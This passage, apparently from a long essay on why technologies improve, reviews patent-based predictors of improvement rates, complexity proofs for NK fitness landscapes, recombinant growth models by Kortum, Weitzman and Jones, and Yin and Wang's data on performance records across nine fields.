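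In this comparison, the bicycle is like the motor. Its gears and wheel size together determine how far it travels with each turn of the pedals, so a builder who fits much smaller wheels has to change the gears too.

Whitney gave two more reasons. When a machine carries a lot of power, side effects such as heat and vibration are powerful too, and designers spend much of their effort predicting and containing them. Machines also have to be small and light, so engineers make one part do several jobs, and any change to that part affects all of those jobs. Chips have some side effects too, since computers have to get rid of waste heat.

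Frenken's advice to spend research money on simplifying technologies has limits. Engineers can remove some interactions by redesigning a product, but if a machine has to transfer power efficiently, others will remain however the engineers arrange its parts.

The word counts only partly support Whitney's argument. Aircraft, power transmission and flywheels, which all carry a lot of power, have the three highest counts. But electrical telecommunications, which carries information, comes fourth. MRI scanners have powerful magnets and CT scanners have high-voltage X-ray tubes, but both rank near the bottom. Either these machines are easier to divide than Whitney's argument suggests, or counting the six words leaves out much of the interaction in them.

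Broekel measured complexity another way, by mapping which components appear together in about 3.1 million European patent applications and calculating how varied the patterns of connection are. Among 655 technologies, younger ones were more complex, and complexity rose between 1980 and 2015. If this kind of complexity slowed improvement, young technologies would generally improve slowly, but information technologies are among the fastest to improve, so Broekel's measure probably captures something other than the number of components a change affects. Broekel notes that without an objective standard for complexity, nobody can tell how well such measures work.

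### Better predictors of improvement

Other features of patents predict a technology's rate of improvement better than the six words do. Basnet and Magee report that Benson and Magee (2015) studied 28 technologies and found a correlation of 0.76 between the rate of improvement and the average number of citations that a field's patents receive in their first three years. That accounts for 58% of the variation, nearly twice as much as the word count does.

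Early citations are probably a result of fast progress. Inventors in a fast-moving field cite recent patents because the older ones are out of date. Citations are therefore useful for forecasting in fields without performance records, but they do not explain why one field improves faster than another. Basnet and Magee give this limitation as their reason for building a theory from interaction and scaling instead.

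Benson and Magee also found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and the number of patents it produced. This is consistent with search models even if more patents mean more trials, because in these models the yearly rate depends on how fast the cumulative number of trials grows, not on how large it is. The finding also fits Basnet and Magee's shared pool, in which most of a field's ideas come from elsewhere.

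Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Magee later predicted a field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the whole network of patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations from later patents to earlier ones pass through it, and fields with more central patents tend to improve faster. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the method to 1,757 technologies that cover about 97% of US patents.

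Another possible cause of fast improvement is that a field with central patents benefits from advances in many other fields, however much its own components interact. But low interaction could also make patents central, because an idea that fits easily into many products will attract more citations. The link between centrality and fast improvement therefore does not show whether interaction matters. A study could at least test whether interaction, as measured by the word count, still helps to predict the rate once the scaling factor and centrality are known. The 1,757 rates from 2021 cannot be used for this, because nearly all of them were predicted from centrality, not measured.

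## Proofs about how hard rugged landscapes are to search, 1996 to 2025

Each model so far assumes a particular way of searching, such as random draws or single changes. Since 1996, computer scientists and mathematicians have proved limits for the NK model that apply to broad classes of search methods, and in some cases to every method. These limits concern how quickly the work grows with the number of components, so they apply even to a faster searcher.

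### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size N, such as N² or N³. Work that grows as 2^N is exponential, and extra speed helps little. A searcher who becomes 1,000 times faster can handle 32 times as many components if the work grows as N², but only ten more if it grows as 2^N.

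NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which anyone can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a design with a performance above 0.8?" is in NP because anyone shown such a design can calculate its performance in polynomial time. A question in NP is NP-complete if an efficient method for answering it would provide an efficient method for answering every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-complete question, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

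### Finding the best design

Weinberger (1996), in *NP Completeness of Kauffman's N-k Model, A Tuneable Rugged Fitness Landscape*, showed that an efficient algorithm can find the best design in one version of the model, but that in a similar version it is NP-complete to decide whether any design exceeds a given performance when K is at least 3. Wright, Thompson and Zhang (2000), in *The computational complexity of N-K fitness functions*, extended the proof to K = 2 for components that depend on others chosen at random.

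Wright and colleagues also identified easy cases. When K is 1, an efficient method finds the best design. The same is true for any fixed K if each component depends only on its neighbours in a row or ring.

Suppose 100 components form a ring and each contribution depends on its own component and the next two (K = 2). An algorithm can go round the ring one component at a time. For each combination of settings of the two latest components, it keeps only the best way to set the earlier ones, because no later contribution depends on the rest. It repeats this for each of the four ways to set the first two components, because the last contributions in the ring depend on them. This finds the best of about 10^30 designs in about 3,200 steps, and each extra component adds only 32 more. But the work roughly quadruples each time K rises by one, so with K = 50 the method would take more steps than there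 are designs.

The algorithm works from the complete table of contributions, which no engineer has. NP-completeness is a strong result because it applies even to a searcher who has this table and needs no trials.

The result also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method succeeds on every landscape, but one might still succeed on nearly all of them. Gao and Culberson (2011), in *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes*, studied random landscapes with a fixed K. They let each component contribute either 0 or 1 and asked whether some design makes every component contribute 1.

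In one version of Gao and Culberson's model, each table entry is 0 with the same probability. They proved that, for almost every large landscape of this kind, an efficient algorithm can determine whether a perfect design exists. Either some component has only zeros in its table, which rules out a perfect design, or zeros are so rare that the components fall into small separate groups and the algorithm can try every combination within each group. In another version, every table has the same number of zeros, and their proofs and experiments suggest that this version is usually easy too. When no perfect design exists, an engineer still has to find the best imperfect one, and their result does not cover that search.

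### Finding a local peak

A searcher might settle for a local peak. The class PLS (polynomial local search) consists of problems that ask for such a peak and for which efficient methods can produce a starting design, calculate any design's performance, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. A problem in the class is PLS-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. The algorithm need not climb to a peak. It could, for example, work one out directly from the table of contributions.

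Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that finding a local peak is PLS-complete for NK landscapes with K of 2 or more. The proof converts another PLS-complete problem, weighted 2SAT, into an NK landscape. Weighted 2SAT is like choosing a bicycle for a customer with a list of wishes that each name two choices, such as "a steel frame or wide tyres, worth 5 points". The task is to find a bicycle whose score no single change improves.

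In the conversion, each wish becomes an extra component whose contribution depends on the two choices in the wish, so K = 2 is enough. One setting of this component is always worth an extra point, so the component has that setting at every local peak. The remaining components form a bicycle that solves the customer's problem. Anyone who could find NK peaks efficiently could therefore solve weighted 2SAT efficiently, and with it every problem in PLS.

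Like NP-completeness, this rules out efficient methods only if some problem in PLS has no efficient solution. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, notes that most researchers consider it unlikely that every problem in PLS has one.

Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper also has a result that needs no assumption, for searchers who move only to better neighbours. Some NK landscapes with K = 2 have starting designs from which every uphill path to a peak has at least 2^(cN) steps, where c is a positive constant, so even perfect foresight would not shorten the climb. The paper does not give the value of c, which greatly affects the minimum number of steps for products of realistic size. If c were 0.1, the climb would take at least 1,024 steps with 100 components and 10^30 with 1,000.

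### Landscapes with only one peak

Local search can also be slow when there is only one peak and a short path leads to it. Kaznatcheev used earlier work on linear programming to show that this happens on some landscapes with N components. A path of at most N improvements leads from every design to the peak, but a searcher who picks helpful changes at random will almost certainly take at least e^(c∛N) steps, where c is another unspecified constant. These landscapes contain no trap like the rim brakes, where changes that hurt separately help together. If c were 1, the climb would take at least about 22,000 steps with 1,000 components and more than 10^43 with a million.

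Kaznatcheev's *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* describes single-peaked landscapes that are also hard for greedy searchers, which always take the best available change. In an example with six components, two improvements are enough to reach the peak, but a greedy searcher takes 14. Each additional pair of components roughly doubles the length of the greedy climb, so with 120 components and one step per second, it would take longer than the age of the universe.

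The table shows which results depend on unproved assumptions.

| Task | Landscapes | Searchers covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best design | NK, K at least 2, random links | All | P ≠ NP |
| Find any local peak | NK, K at least 2 | All | Some PLS problem has no efficient solution |
| Climb to any local peak | Some NK landscapes with K = 2, from some starts | All that take only single uphill changes | None |
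| Climb to the only peak | Some single-peaked landscapes | Those that choose helpful changes at random | None |

Technologies might also improve for decades because the climb to a peak is very long. In most simulations of the NK model, local search soon stops at a peak, but on a hard landscape it might never reach one. Kaznatcheev proposed this for evolution and pointed to a laboratory population of *E. coli* bacteria that was still improving after 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment. He acknowledged in the 2013 paper that the bacteria may instead have been crossing small valleys from one easily found peak to the next. Either process could also produce a falling cost curve.

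### Where small steps are the problem

Some landscapes with very long climbs are easy to search by other methods. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built a landscape from a chain of eight-component groups, each linked only to the groups next to it. From one starting design, every uphill path is exponentially long. But an algorithm that knows the interactions can find the best design efficiently by working along the chain, much as in the ring example.

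*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) describes two landscapes on which every climb is short. Connecting them through one new component can create exponentially long climbs, although short ones may remain. Two subsystems that are each easy to improve could therefore become hard to improve once they share a part.

A greedy searcher is guaranteed to reach a peak fairly quickly when all the interactions involve a few central components. Suppose that once k central components are fixed, the others no longer affect one another. Kaznatcheev's 2026 paper proves that a greedy searcher then reaches a peak in at most 2^(2k) × (N − k + 1) steps, even without knowing which components are central. With 100 components, three of them central, the limit is 6,272 steps. The limit rises quickly as k grows. With 20 central components, some landscapes have starting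 designs from which every climb takes at least 5.9 million steps.

### How fragile the long climbs are

An exponentially long climb must consist almost entirely of tiny improvements. Suppose the best design is ten times as good as the starting one, and a firm accepts only changes that improve performance by at least 1%. It can make at most 231 such improvements, because 1.01^232 is more than 10. With 1,000 components that each have two options, the firm needs at most 232,000 trials to reach a design that no single change improves by at least 1%. That design may be far from the best, but the firm has little reason to care that a true local peak is still many steps away.

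Climbs made of tiny gains also depend on finely balanced numbers. Researchers test this with smoothed analysis, in which they take the worst possible problem, change its numbers slightly at random and calculate how long the search takes on average. In the standard example, Max-Cut, each rivalry between two people has a weight, and the goal is to split the people into two teams with the largest total weight between them. Local search moves one person at a time. Finding a local peak is PLS-complete, but Angel, Peres and colleagues proved in *Local Max-Cut in Smoothed Polynomial Time* (2016) that local search takes polynomial time once the weights are slightly random. According to *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022), this result holds when every pair of people has a weight, and the general bounds for other cases are somewhat weaker.

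Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved a bound on the length of climbs that is only slightly worse than polynomial for all problems in which each rule involves two choices, including weighted 2SAT, which Kaznatcheev converted into NK landscapes. They did this by showing that a long series of moves is very unlikely to consist only of tiny improvements. The costs of real parts are not balanced to many decimal places, so exponentially long climbs are probably rare in engineering, at least where interactions mostly involve pairs of components.

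### Near the top of a random landscape

Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied typical landscapes instead of the worst ones. In their model, N components form a ring, and each component's contribution depends on that component and the next K. The contributions are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and K is a fixed share κ of N. Their results hold with near certainty when N is large.

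An average design scores zero on their scale, so 88% of the maximum means 88% of the way from an average design to the best one. The maximum does not depend on κ. Once K is a fixed share of a large N, more interaction therefore no longer improves the best design, but it still lowers the peaks that local search finds.

For every κ above zero, the number of designs close to the maximum grows exponentially with N. Chen and Tang prove that a great many of these differ from one another in about half their components, as two random designs would. Any two of them are also "completely decoupled", meaning that they differ somewhere in every run of K + 1 neighbouring components. Each contribution depends on one such run, so two decoupled designs share no contributions, and knowing the quality of one doesn't help predict the quality of the other.

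Two designs can be decoupled even if they differ in only a few components. In a ring of 100 components with K = 50, changing only components 1 and 51 redraws every contribution.

A count of pairs shows what must happen near the top. For large N, a random design reaches a share x of the maximum with probability of about 2^(−x²N). About 2^((2−κ−t)N) pairs of designs have a share t of their contributions in common, and both designs in such a pair reach x with probability of about 2^(−2x²N/(1+t)). The expected number of pairs that succeed is therefore close to zero if

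2x² > (2 − κ − t)(1 + t).

The right-hand side is largest when t = (1 − κ)/2. Substituting this value shows that no two different designs above x have any contributions in common if

x > (3 − κ) / (2√2).

At κ = 0.5, any two different designs that both exceed 88% of the maximum must be completely decoupled. When κ is below 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

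A similar count gives the smallest possible difference between two high designs. The table shows the result for κ = 0.5.

| Both designs exceed this share of the maximum | Components in which they must differ |
|---|---|
| 88.4% | at least 13% |
| 95% | at least 25% |
| 99% | at least 38% |

Suppose a firm has a 100-component design at 96% of the maximum and wants to reach another at 97%. It has to either change at least 25 components in a single trial or accept a design below 95% on the way.

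### When the high designs are connected

For small κ, Chen and Tang prove nearly the opposite. For every κ above zero, some barrier remains very close to the maximum, but it can be slight. At κ = 0.1, their bound rules out only paths on which every step changes less than about 0.6% of the components. In a product with 100 components, any step changes at least 1% of them, so the bound rules out no paths.

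If κ is small enough, a path of modest steps connects any two near-best designs without a large loss. For designs within 5% of the maximum, the theorem requires κ to be below 1%. Each step copies a block of components from one design into the other. With 1,000 components and K = 5, at most ten contributions at any stage depend on parts from both designs, and the rest come unchanged from one or the other. The mixture cannot be much worse than the originals, because if it were, the opposite mixture, made from the leftover parts, would be better than the best design.

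The result that applies to a real product depends partly on how finely an engineer divides the product. If each of 1,000 parts depends on five others, κ is 0.5%. If the engineer groups the same parts into ten systems that each depend on three others, κ is 30%. Chen and Tang do not resolve the case where K stays fixed while N grows, which may be the most realistic one for large products. Contributions in real products are also not independent random numbers, since engineers choose which parts to connect and often know roughly what a change will do.

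### Whether a gap makes search hard

Mathematicians use the term "overlap gap property" for this pattern, in which any two near-best solutions are either very similar or very different. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) explains that the property rules out stable algorithms, whose answers change only a little when the problem changes a little. If someone gradually turned one random landscape into another, a stable algorithm's answer would also change gradually, so at some point it would have to cross the gap.

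For several problems, a gap appears just where known algorithms fail. One is to find the largest group of mutual strangers in a random social network. Li and Schramm (2024) report in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* that, after decades of work, the best known algorithms find groups about half the maximum size, and that a gap begins just above that size.

But Li and Schramm also found a gap in the problem of finding the shortest route between two points in a network, which computer science students learn to solve efficiently. In a random network, two different near-shortest routes typically have almost no links in common, so small detours could not turn one into the other. The standard algorithms still find the shortest route because they build it up from shorter ones instead of adjusting a complete route.

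*The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) agrees that a gap does not rule out every efficient algorithm, but argues that one that succeeds must often use the problem's structure in a fundamentally new way. Chen and Tang mention the connection between gaps and hardness but do not prove a limit for any algorithm. Their result is good evidence that small steps fail near the top, but weaker evidence that all methods fail there.

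### Good designs instead of the best

Engineers usually need a good design, and the gap begins far above the level where local search stops. The table compares the gap's threshold with the average height of a local peak for 100 components, calculated with Altenberg's formula. All values are shares of the maximum, and they are approximate because Chen and Tang's results are for very large N.

| Interaction share κ | Designs above this level are completely decoupled | Average local peak |
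|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 26% |

A local searcher at κ = 0.5 typically gets stuck on an ordinary local peak a third of the way up. It needs a way off that peak, perhaps a long jump or a restart from another design. Removing the barrier at 88% would not help, because that barrier does not explain why the searcher gets stuck.

The NP-completeness proofs also don't rule out finding good designs efficiently. Wright and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximately optimal design for any pattern of interactions. But the algorithm requires the table of contributions as input, whereas engineers have to learn about the landscape through trials.

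The number of trials needed depends heavily on how much the components interact. If every component affects every other, no way of choosing trials can do better than random draws, whether or not P ≠ NP. If the contributions also follow a bell curve, finding a design halfway to the maximum takes on average about 500 million trials for 100 components and about 2 × 10^16 for 200. If 100 components do not interact at all, 101 trials are enough to find the best design.

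## Models in which each advance adds new options, 1997 to 2026

Inventions often become parts of later inventions. Once the light bulb worked, inventors could use it in desk lamps, spotlights and car headlights. Search models with a fixed pool or a fixed list of components leave this out, so they may exaggerate how much improvement slows. Since the 1990s economists have built models in which successful research improves or enlarges the set of designs that inventors can try next.

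### Growing research and level patenting

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, tried to explain three trends in the United States over about three decades after 1957. Industry employed a growing number of scientists and engineers, productivity also kept rising but more slowly, and domestic patent applications stayed roughly level.

In Kortum's model, each idea applies to one of many goods and has a random quality. Inventors can patent an idea only if it is better than every earlier idea for that good, so the expected number of patents depends only on the number of ideas drawn. Each doubling of total past research adds roughly 0.69 patents per good. If that total doubles every 15 years, the rate of patenting stays constant even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

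A constant rate of patenting gives steady productivity growth only if patents bring the same percentage gain on average, however good the product already is. Kortum proved that this constant average gain requires a Pareto distribution, in which the share of draws with quality above q is proportional to q^(−θ). If θ is 3, each doubling of the best quality makes better draws eight times rarer. In Muth's pool, the share of designs cheaper than c is proportional to c^γ, which has the same form if quality is defined as 1/cost and θ equals γ.

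Excellent draws are much rarer in a thin-tailed pool than in a fat-tailed one. Suppose quality has an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Raising the best quality from 5 to 10 makes better draws about 150 times rarer, and raising it from 10 to 20 makes them another 22,000 times rarer. Each record still adds 1 on average, but that is a gain of 20% when the best quality is 5 and only 5% when it is 20. If records arrive at a steady rate, quality rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks towards zero.

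Even with a Pareto pool, productivity grows steadily only while research keeps growing. In Kortum's model, productivity is proportional to total past research to the power 1/θ, which is Wright's law with research in place of production. Kortum cites estimates of this exponent that are mostly below 0.1. Even at 0.1, a tenfold increase in total research would raise productivity by only 26%. The model reproduces the trends, but with exponents this low, industrial research accounts for only 10% to 20% of US productivity growth.

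### A pool that improves as people search it

The 1994 model left out any benefit that one researcher's success might have for others. Kortum suggested that successes could improve the pool for everyone, and the model published in 1997 included a pool that improves as research accumulates.

*Innovation as a search process*, a textbook treatment of the 1997 model, presents a simpler version. New designs are drawn from a pool whose productivities follow a Pareto distribution with minimum X and exponent θ. If the present product has productivity A, a draw beats it with probability (X/A)^θ. A success raises productivity by a proportion of 1/(θ − 1) on average.

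Suppose θ is 11, which gives an average gain of 10%, and X is 80% of A. About one draw in 12 succeeds. If the pool stays fixed while productivity doubles, a success takes nearly 24,000 draws on average, 2,048 times as many as before. But as the state of the art improves, researchers learn to look for more advanced designs than they could have thought of before. If this learning keeps X at 80% of A, about one draw in 12 still succeeds, and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.

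That assumption is strong because it implies that cost would fall by the same percentage with every dozen trials, which is much faster than any power law. Products that follow Wright's law do not improve this way, at least if their output is a fair measure of trials. In Kortum's own 1997 model, the pool improves less readily, and long-run growth still requires a growing population. Whether a better pool ends diminishing returns therefore depends on how closely it keeps up with the best design.

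### More combinations than anyone can test

In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), inventors combine existing ideas, as plant breeders cross existing varieties, whereas in Kortum's model each idea is a draw with no component parts. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament for a light bulb, combining each with the rest of the bulb.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, illustrates the mechanism with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, inventors who test them all gain 49 new ideas, which they can pair with each other and with the old ones. The table continues the calculation, rounding down and assuming each test costs $1 million.

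| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The sixth round would cost less than a tenth of US economic output in 2020, which was $21 trillion, and the seventh would cost about seven times that output. If the United States spent all of that output on research, it could test 21 million pairs a year and would gain 210,000 ideas, whether it had 153 million pairs to choose from or a trillion. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to develop ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth much more than the supply of ideas does.

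Once this capacity is the limit, the number of useful ideas is proportional to the number of trials, and growth stays steady if people reinvest part of the income from new ideas in research. Returns stay constant only because 1% of pairs always work. Growth could stop if ideas became harder to combine, or accelerate without limit if they became easier to combine. Weitzman examined such cases, but the model gives no way to tell which of them describes the real world. The model also counts useful ideas without comparing them, so a candle and a light bulb count as two useful ideas, even though the light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than the candle.

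Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), including Stuart Kauffman, used a similar process to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods, and technology changes slowly for a very long time before it suddenly takes off. They argue that this process has operated for at least 200,000 years and was certain to end in a takeoff. The model fits the broad history, but a single takeoff provides little evidence for testing it. The model also does not explain why income per person in the United States then grew at a fairly constant rate for a century instead of accelerating further. Weitzman's limit on capacity could explain this steady growth.

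Turning an invention into a component makes products that contain it easier to assemble, but it also increases the number of combinations that inventors have to search. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, compare this to coining a word. The word "GPS" shortens descriptions of anything that uses a global positioning system, but it enlarges the vocabulary. They also found, in historical data from three fields, that new technologies build on earlier combinations.

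### The best of many recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) combined Weitzman's growing number of combinations with Kortum's search for the best draw. In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of n ingredients, so there are 2^n recipes. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe that researchers have evaluated.

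Jones's main theorem links the best draw to the number of draws. Let M be the number of draws and let p be the chance that the next one beats the best so far. For any continuous distribution, as M grows,

probability that M × p is at least m → e^(−m).

M × p therefore averages 1, so p averages 1/M. After 1,000 trials, the next trial has an average chance of success of 0.1%. The chance is higher for a searcher whose best design is unusually poor, but it exceeds 0.3% for only 5% of searchers.

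The theorem gives the growth of the best draw for any pool. In an exponential pool with an average of 1, a draw exceeds z with probability e^(−z). Setting M × e^(−z) equal to 1 gives

best value ≈ ln M.

If researchers evaluate every recipe, M is 2^n and the best value is about n × ln 2, or 0.69n. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the best value is about 14. With 40 there are about a trillion, and the best value is about 28. Doubling the number of ingredients doubles productivity, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity does too. In Jones's model, productivity keeps growing this way even though the values of recipes are drawn from a thin-tailed distribution that never improves.

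Not every pool gives this result. The table shows how the best draw grows in five of the distributions that Jones considers.

| Distribution | Best of M draws, roughly | M grows by a fixed percentage a year | M = 2^n and n grows by a fixed percentage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | M^(1/θ) | Constant percentage growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln M) | Falling percentage growth | Rising percentage growth |
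| Exponential | ln M | Same amount added each year | Constant percentage growth |
| Normal | √(2 ln M) | Shrinking amounts added | Constant percentage growth, at half the rate |
| Gompertz | ln(ln M) | Shrinking amounts added | Same amount added each year |

Jones wanted to avoid Kortum's strong assumption that the pool follows a Pareto distribution. His condition covers more of the familiar distributions, but it excludes the lognormal, which would arise naturally if the qualities of many parts multiplied one another. With a lognormal pool, growth would accelerate.

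### Patents as a test

Steady growth requires only a constant number of records per year in Kortum's model, where each record is a large improvement, but a rising number in Jones's, where records become smaller in percentage terms. The number rises in Jones's model because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which adds roughly 0.69 records on average, and the number of new ingredients per year keeps rising.

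The US patent office granted American inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's prediction. But by 2019 it was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to inventors in the United States. Kortum had left out foreign patents because they mostly come from research done abroad. Jones argues that the total is the relevant figure, because a country benefits from foreign ideas too.

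Part of the rise may come from changes in patent law, so Jones also looked at the years before 1990, when patents increased in 121 of 129 technology classes. Jones also used a count of breakthrough patents by Kelly and colleagues, who used patent text to identify patents that were both new and influential. The annual number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. This evidence favours Jones's model over Kortum's, but only moderately, because patent counts are an unreliable measure of the number of records when inventors can patent a new device that is not better than every earlier one.

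### The cost of evaluating recipes

Jones's model changes the number of trials but not the return on each. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the best recipe found after M trials still improves only as ln M. A laboratory that tests one recipe per second could try every combination of 20 ingredients in 12 days, but combinations of 40 would take about 35,000 years, and the best of them would be only twice as good. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe.

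*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* objects that Jones assumes researchers can sort through all the combinations without using any resources, and use them only on the promising ones. If each evaluation used resources, the number of evaluations could grow only as fast as those resources, and growth would slow. Jones replies that people can immediately discard most bad recipes, such as the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of possibilities.

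The reply is reasonable for chicken ice cream but hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. If recipes' values are independent draws, experience with some recipes cannot help anyone guess which others are bad. Chess grandmasters can ignore most moves because similar positions have similar values. Jones acknowledges that recipes with many shared ingredients might have correlated values and leaves this for later work. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, researchers become less able to sort through combinations as the number of combinations grows, and progress slows without stopping. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI helps with the sorting.

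The NK model with full interaction also gives every design an independent value, but its best design stays at about 0.8 however many components there are, because performance is an average of the components' contributions. In Jones's model, the spread of values does not narrow as ingredients are added, so the best value rises with more ingredients.

### Recombination in drugs

Recombination is difficult to measure directly because most products have no standard list of ingredients. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, avoided this problem by studying patented anti-allergy drugs. Chemists can break a small drug molecule into functional groups, groups of atoms that determine how the molecule behaves. Teng counted a drug as novel if it contained a functional group that no earlier drug in the field had used, and as a recombination if it combined known groups that had not appeared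 together before.

Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were recombinations and 13% were novel, and the novel share had declined over time. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, novel drugs brought larger gains in the firm's share price and more citations. In a growth model that Teng fitted to the data, removing recombination reduced growth by 80% in the short run and eliminated it in the long run.

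The counts show that recombination is common and becoming more so. But they come from one class of drugs, and because they cover only molecules that firms patented, they cannot show how many combinations failed for each success. The estimate of an 80% loss also depends on Teng's model, in which truly new ingredients become steadily harder to find.

### Records in nine fields

A more direct test of random draws requires data on failures as well as successes. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, in the order people produced them. Each solution has a performance score that shows whether it set a record.

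| Field | Tasks | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| Artificial intelligence | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on NP-hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 |
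| Laboratory wheel-building | 56 | 1,400 |

In the wheel-building experiments, 280 people in 56 chains tried to improve a wheel, each learning from those before them in their chain. About 85% of all the solutions come from Kaggle, but Yin and Wang found the same three patterns in all nine fields.

The number of records grew faster than ln n but more slowly than n, where n is the number of attempts. Random draws from a fixed pool, as in Muth's model, give about ln n records, while a constant chance of success gives a number proportional to n. So records became rarer in every field, but not as quickly as in Muth's model.

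Waits between records were also very uneven, and most attempts fell in a few long stretches without progress. Muth's model predicts such waits too.

Random draws also fail to reproduce the third pattern. In a fixed pool, each trial's chance of setting a record is independent of when earlier records fell, so the time since the last record doesn't help predict the time until the next. In the data, records came in bursts, and long waits tended to precede further long waits. The number of records also varied far more from task to task than independence would allow. If a set of tasks averages 100 records each, independence implies a standard deviation of at most 10. In the data, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the average.

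This third pattern might partly reflect differences between tasks. If progress is quick on some tasks and slow on others, a long wait suggests a slow task and so predicts another long wait, even if records within each task are independent. The excess of records over ln n is stronger evidence against a fixed pool, because random draws give the same expected number of records however difficult the task is.

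### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model that has two kinds of trial. A solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of the scores. With some probability, a trial is a radical reset that draws new scores for every component. Otherwise it is a refinement, which starts from the best solution so far and draws a new score for one component. Searchers keep redrawing that component's score until it improves, then go on to the next.

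The waits for refinements follow from the formula for records. An untouched component has one random score, and the first w − 1 replacements all fail if that original score is the best of w draws, which has probability 1/w. Half of all components therefore improve on the first try, but one in ten needs more than ten tries and one in 1,000 needs more than 1,000. The average of such waits has no limit. Among waits shorter than n trials, though, the average is about ln n, so n refinements produce about

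n / ln n records.

Resets add only about ln n more. The share of refinements hardly affects the shape of the curve. If half of all trials are refinements, the number of records is roughly halved but grows in the same way. The bursts occur because an easy component is soon followed by another fresh one, while a component with an already high score can delay progress for a long time.

The result requires an endless supply of untouched components. Suppose a product has only ten components, and searchers refine one at random in each trial. Once every component has improved several times, the next improvement is hard to find in any of them. The table compares the approximate number of records.

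| Trials | Random draws of whole designs | Refinement of 10 components | Refinement with endless components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 43 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 112 | 72,000 |

With ten components, the number of records eventually grows logarithmically again, though about ten times as fast as for whole designs. An endless supply of components is plausible for a computer program, since people can always add lines, but less so for a wheel. A pool that improves over time could also produce more than ln n records, and typical performance in the contests did rise. The data therefore rule out a fixed pool more firmly than they support this particular alternative.

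### Open and closed contests

In Yin and Wang's model, people who can see the best solution can refine it, while everyone else has to beat it with a solution of their own. The model therefore predicts that records will accumulate faster when entrants publish their solutions.

The contests on NP-hard problems provided a test. In the early contests, every solution was visible immediately. In later ones, the organisers hid all solutions for the first two days and then made them visible. Yin and Wang compared the hidden phase with the same period of the early contests and with the open phase of the same contest. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases over the same interval.

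The comparison within contests is useful because the problem was the same in both phases, and records normally become rarer as a contest goes on. But there were only 19 contests, and some of the records set after entries became visible may have come from entrants combining ideas they had developed separately during the two hidden days. A contest that stayed open for months might show a smaller difference.

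The model also predicts that the record holder in a closed contest will have a lasting advantage. Between the thousandth trial and the millionth, the holder's chance of setting another record should fall by half, and everyone else's by a factor of 1,000. In closed data science contests, the holders' success rate stayed nearly constant, while other entrants' rate fell roughly as 1/n. Skill probably explains part of this gap, since record holders are likely to be better than the average entrant. Yin and Wang expect similar advantages for AI developers that keep their best systems private, but they did not test this.

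### Many records or large ones

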